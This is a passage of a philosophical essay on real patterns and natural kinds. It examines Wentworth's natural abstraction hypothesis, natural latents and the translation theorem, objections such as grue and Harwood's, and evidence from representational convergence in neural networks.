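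This deals well with the switches, but it depends on how we describe the physical states. According to a passage quoted in Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*, an interpretation is simpler when the physical states it groups together are similar to one another and different from the rest. Goodman would ask in what respect they are similar. People who described each switch by whether it matched the key would find the message easy to read, like the people who found a pattern in a random frame of dots. *Computation in Context* (2024) argues that systems compute only relative to a way of labelling their states, and that there can be non-arbitrary grounds for choosing one. If so, those grounds exclude the contrived key, and complexity matters only once we have them. The counterfactual condition depends less on vocabulary, since the brick fails it under any fixed labelling that doesn't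 take account of the sum we have in mind.

### Patterns between theories

Physicists can often derive one theory from another, which gives them a further way to tell good patterns from bad ones. Wallace argues that the objects of a higher-level theory, such as the fluid in the sealed box, are patterns in what a lower-level theory describes. Treating the fluid as simply all its atoms taken together fits the physics badly, because in the clearest derivations Wallace knows, the fluid corresponds to some of the lowest-frequency waves in the distribution of the atoms. A phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a crystal, is likewise a pattern in how the atoms move rather than a group of atoms.

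Physicists have shown that, under suitable conditions, a small number of variables in the box approximately obey laws of their own, the Navier–Stokes equations. Someone who knows the density, velocity and temperature throughout the fluid can predict how they will change without tracking any atoms. Wallace says there is "nothing pragmatic" about this, since it is a mathematical fact about the lower-level theory. Most gerrymandered variables don't obey laws of their own. For example, a thousand atoms scattered at random through the box will soon collide with other atoms, so their present positions and velocities are little help in predicting their later ones.

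This condition excludes many patterns without relying on a privileged vocabulary, because changing the words does not change which information is enough to predict its own future. But it gives no reason to prefer one vocabulary over another that carries the same information. In fluid dynamics, we could treat density as basic and calculate mass from it, or the other way round, and Wallace thinks there is no further fact about which is right. A grue-like temperature scale that turns upside down at t would also obey its own laws, which would include a switch at t. Wallace could reply, much as Norton does, that this is the same physics in inconvenient units.

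Wallace starts from a lower-level theory and, for simplicity, treats atoms as fundamental. Ladyman thinks we should not assume there is a bottom level. Current physics does not supply one, since it has the Standard Model of particles and general relativity but no single fundamental theory. Wallace reads Ladyman and Ross as saying that real patterns relate objects to phenomena within a level rather than connecting levels. Ladyman and Ross therefore can't use Lewis's method of measuring every definition from a list of fundamental properties.

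Ladyman also warns that the Game of Life is misleading, because it has a bottom level, the grid, and gliders appear in only one kind of data. Scientists usually accept an object only when different kinds of measurement provide evidence of it. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, but accepted them after studying magnetism on the ocean floor. The physicist Henri Poincaré came to believe in atoms when measurements of quite different processes gave the same value for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter.

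This requirement is good at excluding patterns contrived to fit one dataset. A random string that someone has written out twice fails because it leaves no trace in any other measurement, though it passed Suñé and Martínez's test. To apply the requirement, we must decide which measurements differ in kind, but scientists can often agree on that while disagreeing about the object. The requirement doesn't help with grue, because all measurements so far, of every kind, were made before t.

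In *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse, Petersen and Ross collect these views, along with applications to biological species and the measurement of economic welfare. One contributor doubts that any of the proposed conditions can succeed.

### Is any pattern unreal?

McAllister argues that if any pattern is real, all of them are. Any dataset can be written as any pattern of the same length plus a remainder. The ellipsoid that describes the equatorial bulge leaves a large remainder, and a more detailed pattern leaves a smaller one. In McAllister's view, no property of the remainder can show that a pattern fails to correspond to something in the world.

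McAllister argues that projectibility does not help us pick out the real patterns, because every pattern also appears in the next dataset, with some amount of noise. If a pattern had 10% noise in the old data and has 40% in the new, we have only learnt that our estimate of the noise was too low. Any limit on acceptable noise would be our own choice. Economy of description does not help either. A structure might produce a pattern that compresses the results of one experiment very well. We could repeat the experiment with other causes at work, chosen so that some bogus pattern compresses the new results better, even though the structure is still there and has the same effect.

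McAllister's positive argument is that the world causes the whole of a dataset, so it must cause every component, including what we call noise. For example, astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the absorption lines added by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere. In 2005, R. Elizabeth Griffin went back to those lines to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

The ozone example shows that noise can contain real patterns, but not that every component of a measurement is one. The world can cause a total without separately causing each of the numbers we choose to split it into. Suppose we take a thousand measurements of sea level and subtract a different telephone number from each. Each measurement is then the sum of a telephone number and a remainder. A higher sea would have changed only the remainders, whereas more ozone would have changed the absorption lines.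 Knowing the telephone numbers also doesn't shorten a description of sea level, so they are not a pattern in Dennett's sense.

The argument about economy is stronger. It shows that a real pattern may be hard to detect in a particular dataset. Suñé and Martínez allow for this, because their definition only requires a pattern to be indispensable for at least one dataset. If we arrange causes so that a supposedly bogus pattern compresses the results, something does produce that pattern in them.

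McAllister (2011), in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us*, concluded that the world contains all possible structures. If this is right, "real" no longer distinguishes phosphorus from phosphorus-or-sandwiches. The two still differ, because generalising from samples works better for phosphorus. McAllister treats a rise in noise as only a correction to an estimate, but for anyone making predictions it is the main thing to know about a pattern. He thinks scientists' interests determine which patterns they study, such as straight lines or patterns with low noise. Dupré also thought that interests select among real groupings, but he did not count every grouping as real.

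### What learners extract

A learner can't consider every pattern, so it may be more useful to ask which ones a learner would find. Gładziejewski argues that to learn is to extract real patterns. The argument starts from the rule that could rank Jones's and Brown's patterns, which is to choose the model M of data D that minimizes L(M) + L(D|M), the length of the model plus the length of its errors.

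In an ideal code, something with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so probable things have short names. The total length is then

L(M) + L(D|M) = −log₂ P(M) − log₂ P(D|M).

By Bayes's theorem, the model that minimizes this sum is also the most probable given the data. Gładziejewski connects this with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model to reduce the errors. On this account, seeing a door means having a model that predicts a rectangular shape from the front, resistance to a push and a sound when someone knocks. A brain in a vat that received the same signals would find the same patterns, so we can learn the structure of our experience from them, but not what produces it.

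Choosing a language here amounts to choosing prior probabilities, as it does in Solomonoff's method. Gładziejewski says that evolution, development and learning shape the form of the brain's model. That may explain why people share a language of thought, as Quine's innate spacing of qualities may, but it does not show that other learners must have the same language.

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) offers a mathematical reason why different observers might agree on concepts. Ordinary compression only has to make a description short. Abram Demski explains in *Condensation and relevance* that condensation also sorts the information into separate pieces, so that answering a typical question requires only a few of them.

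Suppose someone tosses a red, a green and a blue coin. One friend will ask how the red and green coins landed, and another will ask about the red and blue ones. We could store the three results separately, in three bits, and look up two bits to answer either friend. Or we could store whether red matches green, whether green matches blue, and whether the number of heads is odd. These three bits also determine all three results, but we would need to look up all of them to answer either friend. The two records are equally compressed, but the first makes the answers easier to retrieve. The test with A₁ and A₂ could not make this kind of distinction.

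According to *Elementary condensation*, Eisenstat's claim is roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on it. *A summary of condensation* notes that, by contrast, the way we divide a model of the world into concepts often seems arbitrary, because it depends on the learner's prior and other details. *Research directions in condensation* calls the central result the objectivity theorem.

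The theorem applies to a given family of variables, which in the example are the two answers the friends want. If they had instead asked whether red matches green and whether green matches blue, the second record would have been better. Condensation therefore gives learners who observe the same variables a reason to arrive at the same concepts, however different their priors, but it takes the division into variables as given.

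## What the natural abstraction hypothesis says about kinds

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis while working on how to make AI systems do what people want. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the positions of particles, so a precise statement of what they want needs some account of what trees and cars are. Wentworth's 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* claims that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information about the system that matters far away; that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this sort; and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

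An abstraction, in this sense, leaves out most of a system's details and keeps what is useful for prediction. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but we need only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In practice, someone who controls perhaps a dozen variables can get a sled to go the same speed every time, although its speed could have depended on many others, such as the phase of the moon.

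### The separate claims

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), split the hypothesis into smaller claims, which one can accept or reject separately. The main ones are these:

1. The world abstracts well. For example, engineers can predict what a computer will do from the voltages on its chips, without following the electrons.
2. Most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. Some may track a gear's speed and others its temperature, but none track the exact motion of one atom inside it.
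3. The set of these abstractions is roughly discrete. Minds track speed or temperature, and not an arbitrary mixture such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature.
4. General-purpose minds can learn all of them. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will acquire one from very few examples.
5. Humans and trained AI models are both among the minds that use these abstractions.
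6. Natural abstractions are functions of information that the world repeats in many places. We can work out a gear's speed from any small patch of it, but we can't work out the velocity of one atom from a patch on the other side.

The sixth claim is interesting only if most information is not repeated in this way. Jenner and colleagues say it might not be, because things directly affect only what is near them. Information has to pass through many intermediate steps to reach distant places, and noise destroys most of it on the way. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is heading, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because those movements never affect the mouse in a way it could predict.

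Natural abstractions include much more than kinds. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth considers a house with an antenna that beams out an episode of *The Simpsons*. All the air in the beam carries the episode, so the episode is a natural abstraction in that region, but nobody would call it a natural kind. A kind is more like one value of a variable, as gold is one value of the variable "which element a sample is made of".

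### Starting from the territory or from minds

*The Plan* (2025), an annual update on this research, describes Wentworth's standard example, a gas in a sealed box. Every time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows. If each collision multiplied it by ten, an error of one part in a trillion would be as large as the velocity itself after twelve collisions, and a molecule of air collides several billion times a second. An observer's knowledge of individual molecules therefore soon becomes useless. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box do not change, and they are soon the only information that still helps to predict the gas. Wentworth argues that this is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because each starts with some uncertainty.

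Wentworth calls this a territory-first approach, because the explanation is mostly about the gas and hardly mentions minds. It resembles Wallace's argument that a fluid is a real pattern because a few variables approximately obey laws of their own. Wentworth says so few variables remain useful because chaos wipes out the rest.

A mind-first approach begins with learners. Researchers would train neural networks of several designs on real-world images or video, find out how each network represents this data, and look for what the representations have in common. Quine and Gärdenfors also began with learners, though mostly with animals and people. Wentworth thinks this approach is much less developed than the other. The evidence so far is mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal features, but Jenner and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment on a mathematical task in which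 networks of the same design learned different representations even when trained on the same data in the same order.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without being one of the observations itself, such as which coin someone has drawn from a bag. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give two conditions that make a latent variable Λ natural. For two observables, X₁ and X₂, they are:

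- Mediation. X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given Λ, so once Λ is known, neither tells anything more about the other.
- Redundancy. Each observable is enough by itself to determine Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose someone chooses red or blue ink at random and uses it to write a random digit on each of two cards. The colour of the ink is a natural latent because we can learn it from either card (redundancy) and, once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one card from the other (mediation). The colour together with the first digit satisfies mediation but not redundancy, since we can't learn the first digit from the second card. If the two cards also had the same randomly chosen shape, the colour alone would satisfy redundancy but not mediation, and the natural latent would be the colour and the shape together. A natural latent therefore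 contains all the information that the observables share and no other information.

An earlier definition of Wentworth's used repeated replacement. Someone throws away one of the two cards and writes a random new one that fits the remaining card, then does the same with the other card, and so on. The digits soon bear no relation to the original ones, but the colour never changes, so the colour is the information that the cards hold redundantly.

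Natural latents do not always exist. For the bag with a 90% coin and a 10% coin, the identity of the coin satisfies mediation over two tosses, but one toss leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so redundancy fails. No other variable satisfies both conditions either. All four results of the two tosses are possible, so anything we could read off either toss with certainty would have to be the same in every case.

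If each observable is a batch of eleven tosses, the average uncertainty about the coin after seeing one batch is only about 0.0015 bits, so two batches have an approximate natural latent. Most natural latents of interest are approximate. In the gas, any chunk of moderate size gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and chunks that are far enough apart are nearly independent once we know the temperature.

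### The translation result

Wentworth and Lorell ask when the concepts in one model must have counterparts in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂ and assign the same probability to every combination of values. Each agent also has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, meaning that it fully explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent can otherwise be anything. Alice can then be sure that Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is natural.

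In the card example, suppose Alice's latent is the colour of the ink, and some value of Bob's latent leaves both colours possible. Given that value, Bob could still learn from a red first card that the second is red, so his latent would not fully explain the dependence between the cards, contrary to the assumption. Every value of Bob's latent must therefore fix the colour, whatever else it includes.

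In the other direction, Bob could use the whole first card as a latent, because once he knows it, he learns nothing more about the second card by looking at the first again. He could also use the whole second card. For Alice's latent to be a function of every latent Bob might choose, each card alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

When both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information, though their labels may differ. Alice may call the colours red and blue while Bob calls them 0 and 1. The theorem also does not determine which values of a variable are more alike. But if the variable has separate values, such as the chemical elements, Alice and Bob must sort things into the same groups, which is most of what a theory of kinds needs.

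The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, and then another thousand. The second batch nearly always shows whether the first had more heads or more tails, with an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the coin's bias must also determine which side was more common in the first batch, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

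Wentworth and Lorell present this as an answer to a problem of indeterminacy they credit to Quine: two models can make exactly the same predictions while having radically different internal structures. The 1975 Quine paper they cite is about rival theories that fit the same observations. The theorem answers part of this problem, because models that agree on a natural latent can still differ in everything else. Suppose one physicist thinks heat is an invisible fluid and another thinks it is the motion of molecules. If their theories make the same predictions about two distant parts of a gas, and each has a latent that explains why those parts are related, then both theories must contain something equivalent to temperature. The physicists can still disagree completely about what heat is.

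### How much realism the hypothesis needs

The claim that the world abstracts well requires only patterns of the kind Dennett described, which allow a shorter description of the data or work for anyone who uses them. Even a conventionalist who thinks that we invented the class of horses can accept that some summaries predict better than others.

The claim that most minds learn the same abstractions is harder to classify as realist or conventionalist, because minds could agree for two reasons. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares this with the evolution of sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because both had to swim fast with little effort. The shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, look quite different. Minds might likewise converge because they face similar data and pressures, and diverge when their designs differ. If so, a conventionalist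 could accept the convergence and attribute it to shared habits. Wentworth's explanation is more realist. It requires that what an observer thinks or wants does not affect which information survives in the gas or is repeated in every patch of a gear. It does make a weak assumption about minds, that observers measure with limited precision.

The claim that natural abstractions are discrete is a stronger commitment than either of these. It means that a concept is separate from its neighbours, with no smooth series of equally good concepts in between. A discrete concept can still have unclear edges. "Tiger" could be one even if there is no fact about whether a liger is a tiger. Jenner and colleagues allow for some ambiguity, as long as it is too small for different abstractions to blend into one another. Dupré's promiscuous realism does not require discreteness, and could accept many groupings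 that differ only slightly.

No theorem yet shows that natural abstractions are discrete. The mathematics picks out all the redundant information without dividing it into parts. In the gas, we could replace energy with energy per molecule, keep the number of molecules, and still have the same information. *The Plan* suggests looking for parts of a summary that are natural over different pieces of a system. Suppose a distant gear in the same machine turns with the first one but has a separate temperature. From the distant gear we can learn the first gear's speed but not its temperature, so we can't learn the mixture of three times one plus twice the other. Speed is therefore a natural latent between the two gears, but the mixture is not. This is a promising way to separate the two variables, but it works only where different parts of the world share different information, and nobody has shown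 that this happens often enough to make most abstractions discrete.

The claim that general minds can learn every natural abstraction is about learners, not kinds. A realist could reject it, as Locke might have, by holding that we cannot learn some real divisions. Jenner and colleagues make an exception for abstractions too detailed for a smaller mind to handle.

If humans use natural abstractions, as the hypothesis holds, then our everyday categories are mostly good ones. Wentworth's main evidence is how quickly children learn words. An image made of only 20 black or white dots has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible forms. A child who treated every way of sorting these into apples and non-apples as equally likely would have to be told whether each one was an apple. Real images have far more than 20 dots, yet in the AXRP interview Wentworth says that babies learn "apple" from one or two examples,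 so they must have ruled out nearly all the ways of sorting before they heard the word. This is convincing, but Quine's innate spacing of qualities would also explain the fast learning. People have similar brains as well as similar surroundings, so the categories they share are only weak evidence about other minds.

The hypothesis does not need essences, since a variable can be natural even if no single property is necessary for any of its values. It also does not need Lewis's perfectly natural properties. Temperature, for example, is not fundamental, and whether distant parts of a gas share it does not depend on how long its definition would be in the language of particle physics.

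The hypothesis doesn't require a single correct taxonomy. Different minds may learn different subsets of the abstractions, and different parts of the world have different natural latents. A sailor who groups dolphins with fish and a vet who groups them with horses could each be tracking a natural abstraction. The hypothesis is therefore a form of pluralism, but a limited one, because the world determines which abstractions are natural.

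The list includes things people have made. Jenner and colleagues think that cars are probably natural abstractions in the same way as trees, although philosophers dispute whether artefacts can be natural kinds. Even money might qualify, though it fails Chakravartty's test for realism. An alien could learn about money by watching any large group of shoppers, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that aliens who studied Earth would acquire the concept. The test for a natural abstraction is whether an observer can find the pattern without sharing the practice, so a pattern that depends on minds can pass.

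### Clusters, patterns and bottlenecks

Of the older accounts, Boyd's property clusters are the closest to natural latents. In both, something explains why certain properties occur together. In the numerical model of a common kind, where 90% of members and 10% of other things have each property, membership satisfies mediation by the same arithmetic as for the two coins. If the kind has 22 such properties, membership is an approximate natural latent between one half of them and the other. The redundancy condition is thus a counterpart to Mill's idea that members of the best kinds share a great many properties.

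A natural latent does not require a mechanism that holds the properties together, so electrons are not a problem for the theory. In this respect it is closer to Slater's view that a stable cluster of properties is enough for a kind.

Mediation is a stricter condition than Boyd or Slater imposed. Wings remain informative about egg-laying even when we know an ant's species, so species alone is not a natural latent over the ant's features, though species and caste together might be. With this stricter condition, the theory offers a proof that other models of the same observations must contain the same variable. Neither Boyd nor Slater had such a proof.

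Natural latents are also real patterns in Dennett's sense. Recording the colour of the ink once, instead of once for each card, saves one bit with two cards and 99 bits with a hundred. But many patterns that save bits are not natural latents. In a long random string written out twice, for example, the sequence formed by every third digit passes the test that Suñé and Martínez proposed for real patterns. It also satisfies redundancy, since we can read it off either copy, but it fails mediation, because the two copies still share all the other digits. Only the whole string, or something that carries the same information, satisfies both conditions. The theory thus excludes a gerrymandered pattern that the compression test accepts, although it still does not determine how to divide the string into parts.

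Dennett thought that Jones and Brown could find different but equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour. The translation result doesn't contradict this, because it applies only to people who make the same predictions, and Jones and Brown do not. The broader hypothesis is in tension with Dennett's example, though, because if most minds learn abstractions from the same small set, lasting disagreements like theirs should be rare.

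Franklin-Hall's categorical bottlenecks are categories that serve inquirers with many different aims. The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a physical reason for such categories to exist. If only a little information about a system reaches distant places, everyone making predictions there has to use that information, whatever they want to predict. Where information goes then determines which categories are bottlenecks, so nobody has to count the inquirers each category serves or decide how much weight to give those with bizarre interests. But someone still has to decide beforehand how to divide the world into observables.

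The hypothesis also covers many more minds than Franklin-Hall's claim, which considers only inquirers fairly similar to us. Wentworth expects agreement from aliens and from AI systems whose design has little in common with a brain. Evidence that people with different interests share a category supports Franklin-Hall's claim directly, but it supports Wentworth's only to the extent that the reason they share it would apply to those other minds.

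## Which objections carry over to natural abstractions

Many objections to the older accounts of kinds relied on redescribing things. A suitable choice of words, dimensions or programming language made grue as simple or as convex as green. Two observables are independent given their natural latent, and either one is enough to determine it. Natural latents survive some redescriptions but not others.

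### What happens to grue

Suppose each mine is equally likely to contain only green stones or only blue ones. A gemologist examines one stone from a mine before t and a second, newly dug up, after t. We would describe the two possible results as "green, green" and "blue, blue". People whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would describe them as "grue, bleen" and "bleen, grue". They would say that the two stones always differ, but they could still infer either stone's description from the other's. In both languages the natural latent is the same bit, which distinguishes green mines from blue ones.

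Renaming the values of an observable never changes what we can infer from it, so the same variables still satisfy both conditions. Goodman's point that each language can define the other's words is therefore no objection to natural latents.

The grue problem returns when two people make different predictions. Suppose the gemologist examines two stones from each mine before t and a third after t. Alice expects each mine's third stone to be the same colour as the first two, while Bob expects the colour to switch.

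| | Stones 1 and 2, before t | Stone 3, after t |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | both green or both blue | the same colour as the others |
| Bob | both green or both blue | the opposite colour |

On either view, any one stone determines the other two, so there is an exact natural latent of one bit. Nothing in the definition favours Alice's world over Bob's. Alice and Bob agree completely about the first two stones, so the translation result applies to those stones and implies that they sort mines into the same two groups. They will still bet on opposite colours for the third stone. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this, since they require the agents to agree only about certain observables, not about everything in their models.

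The theory thus describes which concepts suit a given set of predictions, but not which predictions to make. This is not a flaw in the theorem, which was never meant to justify induction. But it matters for the broader hypothesis, because minds that share all their concepts in this sense could still expect different futures. To rule that out, we need something else, such as natural selection or a preference for short programs, and grue raised problems for both.

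### Who divides the world into observables?

Wentworth and Lorell call it crucial that the two agents can agree on some way to break up what they observe. An example with three fair coin tosses, whose results are A, B and C, shows how important this is.

| First observable | Second observable | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and C | A |
| B and A | B and C | B |
| A | B and C | none, except a constant |

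In the top row, both observables include A, and the remaining coins are independent given A. In the bottom row, the observables share no information. Both rows contain the same three results. Alice and Bob could agree about every probability and still find different natural latents, or none, because they divided the tosses differently.

Stranger variables can also be natural latents. One example is M, which records whether A matches B. If one observable consists of M and B, and the other of M and C, the natural latent is M. The three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each split is a natural latent for some choice of observables. If we number the four outcomes in each group with two binary digits, the group and the two digits are three independent fair bits. We can then put the group in both observables and a different digit in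 each. The natural latent therefore depends on how we divide up the observations, much as the similarities in Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem depended on how we weighted the properties.

Perhaps we can divide the observables by space and time. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them as separated in space, time or both, although their proofs don't require it. Suppose a card in Leeds shows A and B, and a card in York shows A and C. If each observable has to be what we find in one place, the natural latent is A, regardless of anyone's preferences. The rule also excludes "whether the stone in Leeds matches the stone in York" as a single observable, because nobody can check it in one place.

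A follower of Goodman might redraw the map so that parts of Leeds count as next to parts of York. But on that map, sound and heat would appear to jump between distant points, while on ours they pass through everything in between. Renaming the places would not remove this difference in how things interact, though we know only by induction that it will last beyond t. Locality also helps to explain why distant places have so little information in common. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) mentions the Telephone Theorem, by which information that travels far must be approximately conserved along the way, like the energy of a gas.

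Locality doesn't determine how large the regions should be. Wentworth and Lorell choose moderately large chunks of gas that are not too close together, and they similarly group the rolls of a die of unknown bias. If each of a thousand rolls is a separate observable, their theorem gives only a weak guarantee. If the rolls are split into two batches of 500, the batches yield nearly the same estimate of the bias, and the guarantee is much better. These choices are sensible, but they rely on some knowledge of gases and dice.

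Locality is less useful for kinds. Boyd's theory explains why a tiger's stripes occur together with its claws and its habits, and it makes little sense to ask which region of space a habit occupies. We could treat each tiger as one observable, since different tigers are in different places, but we would first have to divide matter into animals. Physics can help with that, because animals, like Lewis's cat Bruce, have sharp physical edges. Locality therefore seems a good answer for temperature and the speed of a gear, and a fair one for kinds of separate objects, although it doesn't tell us which features of an object to count.

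### Senses, limits and goals

Even people who agree on the observables may not need the same summaries. Someone might care only about where one molecule of a gas will be in an hour. The temperature would not help them, since the molecule could be anywhere in the box at any temperature. No other measurement they could realistically make would help either, because the collisions will have destroyed the information. In this case, a person's interests affect which natural abstractions are useful to them, but do not make unnatural ones useful.

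Alfred Harwood thinks interests and other facts about minds matter much more than this. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera may never form the concept of blue. A spider doesn't have the brain to understand what Bulgaria is. A system with unlimited memory could do without abstractions by storing the right response to every situation.

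Harwood's main example of the effect of goals is a game on a board of six by six pixels, each black or white at random. A player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the pixel under it. One player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. If this player has to use a short program, it will probably sort the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half". A second player has the same view of the board and the same limit on its program, but scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the central four-by-four square. It will probably sort them into "rim" and "middle". Ten of the 18 pixels in each half lie on the rim, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help us predict whether it is on the rim.

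The example shows that goals can produce concepts, but it is a special case. The pixels start out random and independent, so no part of the board carries information about any other, and there is no natural latent for the players to find. The game therefore doesn't show that goals would lead players to ignore a natural latent if there were one. A commenter on the essay added that if both players used the same board, each would have to predict the other's actions. Given enough ability, both would then learn all four regions.

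Wentworth replied to Harwood that minds need to interact with mostly the same environment, but do not need similar senses, limits or goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. Wentworth also requires that a mind's goals and surroundings reward general-purpose abilities, and that the mind acquires them. If capable minds with different limits and goals failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis.

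Harwood's players have no reason to develop general abilities, because each has one fixed task. A player that had to study the board before learning how to score would do well to track rows and columns, which give short definitions of the halves, the rim and many other regions. The animal that both fed in ponds and waded across them was in a similar position.

Wentworth accepts that a mind could model the world in other ways. It could simulate a gas particle by particle, but this might take exponentially more computing power or data. In Wentworth's view, reasoning that is correct and needs little of either uses natural abstractions. This is convincing for gases, because tracking three quantities is so much easier than tracking 10²⁴ molecules that no plausible difference in brains or computers would reverse the advantage. It is less convincing when two summaries need similar amounts of computing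 power and data. For someone who deals with a few animals, this is probably true of grouping dolphins with fish and grouping them with mammals, so small differences in senses or goals could decide between them.

The reply could also make the hypothesis trivial. Wentworth says that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If that is what "general" means, general minds use natural abstractions by definition. Harwood similarly worries that, with enough conditions, the hypothesis would reduce to the claim that identical minds have identical concepts. Wentworth answers that weaker minds should also draw on the same discrete set of abstractions, which is a substantial prediction but still unproved. One could instead measure generality by success at a wide range of tasks, but someone would have to choose the range, much as Franklin-Hall had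 to decide which inquirers count.

Harwood suggests separating the claim that the world has an objective set of abstractions from the claim that most minds will use them. One might try to connect the two claims by proving that an agent can't do better than chance at achieving its goals unless it can express those goals in the objective abstractions. Such a theorem would answer the pixel game objection more directly than Wentworth's argument about required resources does.

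### Does physics have one set of joints?

The gas in a box is the standard example of a natural abstraction, but describing it also involves choices. To calculate the entropy of a classical gas, physicists divide its possible microscopic states into small cells and count the cells that fit what they have measured. The answer depends on the size of the cells, but halving that size adds the same amount to every entropy and leaves the differences unchanged. The choice of what to measure matters more. The theory of natural abstractions gives a reason to choose the quantities that remain informative after many collisions.

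Temperature also has different physical bases in different systems. In a simple gas it reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, but light has a temperature too, without containing any molecules. If natural abstractions had to correspond to a single microscopic property, temperature would not qualify. But when gas and light in a box have reached equilibrium, we can work out the temperature from either, so it can be a natural latent between them even though they are made of different things.

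A more general worry is that physics is a patchwork of theories, each suited to a certain scale. Treating light as rays works well when its wavelength is much smaller than everything around it. But where rays focus, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness, while real light forms fine bands that only a wave theory can explain. The concepts of one theory do not turn smoothly into those of the other as the wavelength changes. A mind that had studied only one scale might therefore share few concepts with a mind that had studied only another.

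This counts against the idea that all minds will reach a unified picture of reality. The natural abstraction hypothesis is compatible with a patchwork, because different parts of the world may have different natural latents. It requires only that minds studying the same things at the same scale find the same latents, and that a general-purpose mind can learn the concepts of a new scale when it needs to. Human physicists have learnt to use both rays and waves, which is some evidence for this, though only from one species.

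### Is convergence between AI systems evidence of joints?

AI systems offer a way to test the natural abstraction hypothesis on minds other than ours. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge.

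One common test uses nearest neighbours. Researchers give an image model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each item, they find the ten others that each model represents as most similar to it, then count how many appear on both lists. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between items at once.

Both measures need a baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can look more alike by chance. One reason is that CKA tends to rise when models use longer lists of numbers to represent each item. Researchers also often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 24 layers have 576 possible pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to find out how high the scores would be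 if the models had nothing in common. After they corrected for this, the trend towards convergence in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links that two models had in common. This overlap remained after the same correction and generally grew with the models' abilities. The agreement was much weaker when they also required the lengths of the links to match. This is not a problem for natural latents, because the translation result doesn't imply that two minds will agree about distances.

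The agreement may still be rather coarse. The original test used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so two items might count as neighbours just because nothing closer was available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million items. The average overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, while pairs of image models and pairs of language models stayed about as similar as before. For a photo of a car, for instance, the image model's nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose, while the language model's may be captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, which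 only partly overlaps with those of others.

The theory of natural latents should lead us to expect roughly this result. A photo shows a car's pose but a caption usually doesn't mention it, so the two have broad categories such as "car" in common, but not the pose. The result does rule out the stronger claim that models will come to represent everything in the same way whatever data they learn from.

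Even the categories that models share might come from people, who took the photographs, chose what to include in them and wrote the captions. If the world has joints, we should expect models trained on this material to converge, but we should expect much the same if they are only copying human habits. Suppose convergence has a probability of 90% on the first view and 80% on the second. Observing it should then raise the odds of the first view against the second by only an eighth. Both explanations could also be true, since people may photograph and name cars separately from trees because cars and trees really are different.

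Models of molecules and materials provide a better test, because they aren't trained on everyday categories. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models, including some that read chemical formulas as text and others that use the positions of atoms in three dimensions. For small molecules, the representations of these two types matched each other better than those of image and language models do. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately also had representations more like the best model's. Shared photographs and captions can't explain these results, but shared goals might, since the materials models were all trained to predict the same quantity.

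The same study also found that, on materials like those they were trained on, models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than models with the same design but different training data. On very different structures, nearly all the models predicted badly and represented much the same incomplete information, in ways that depended on their design. Models can therefore agree because they are all missing the same information, so their agreement is better evidence of real divisions when they also predict well.

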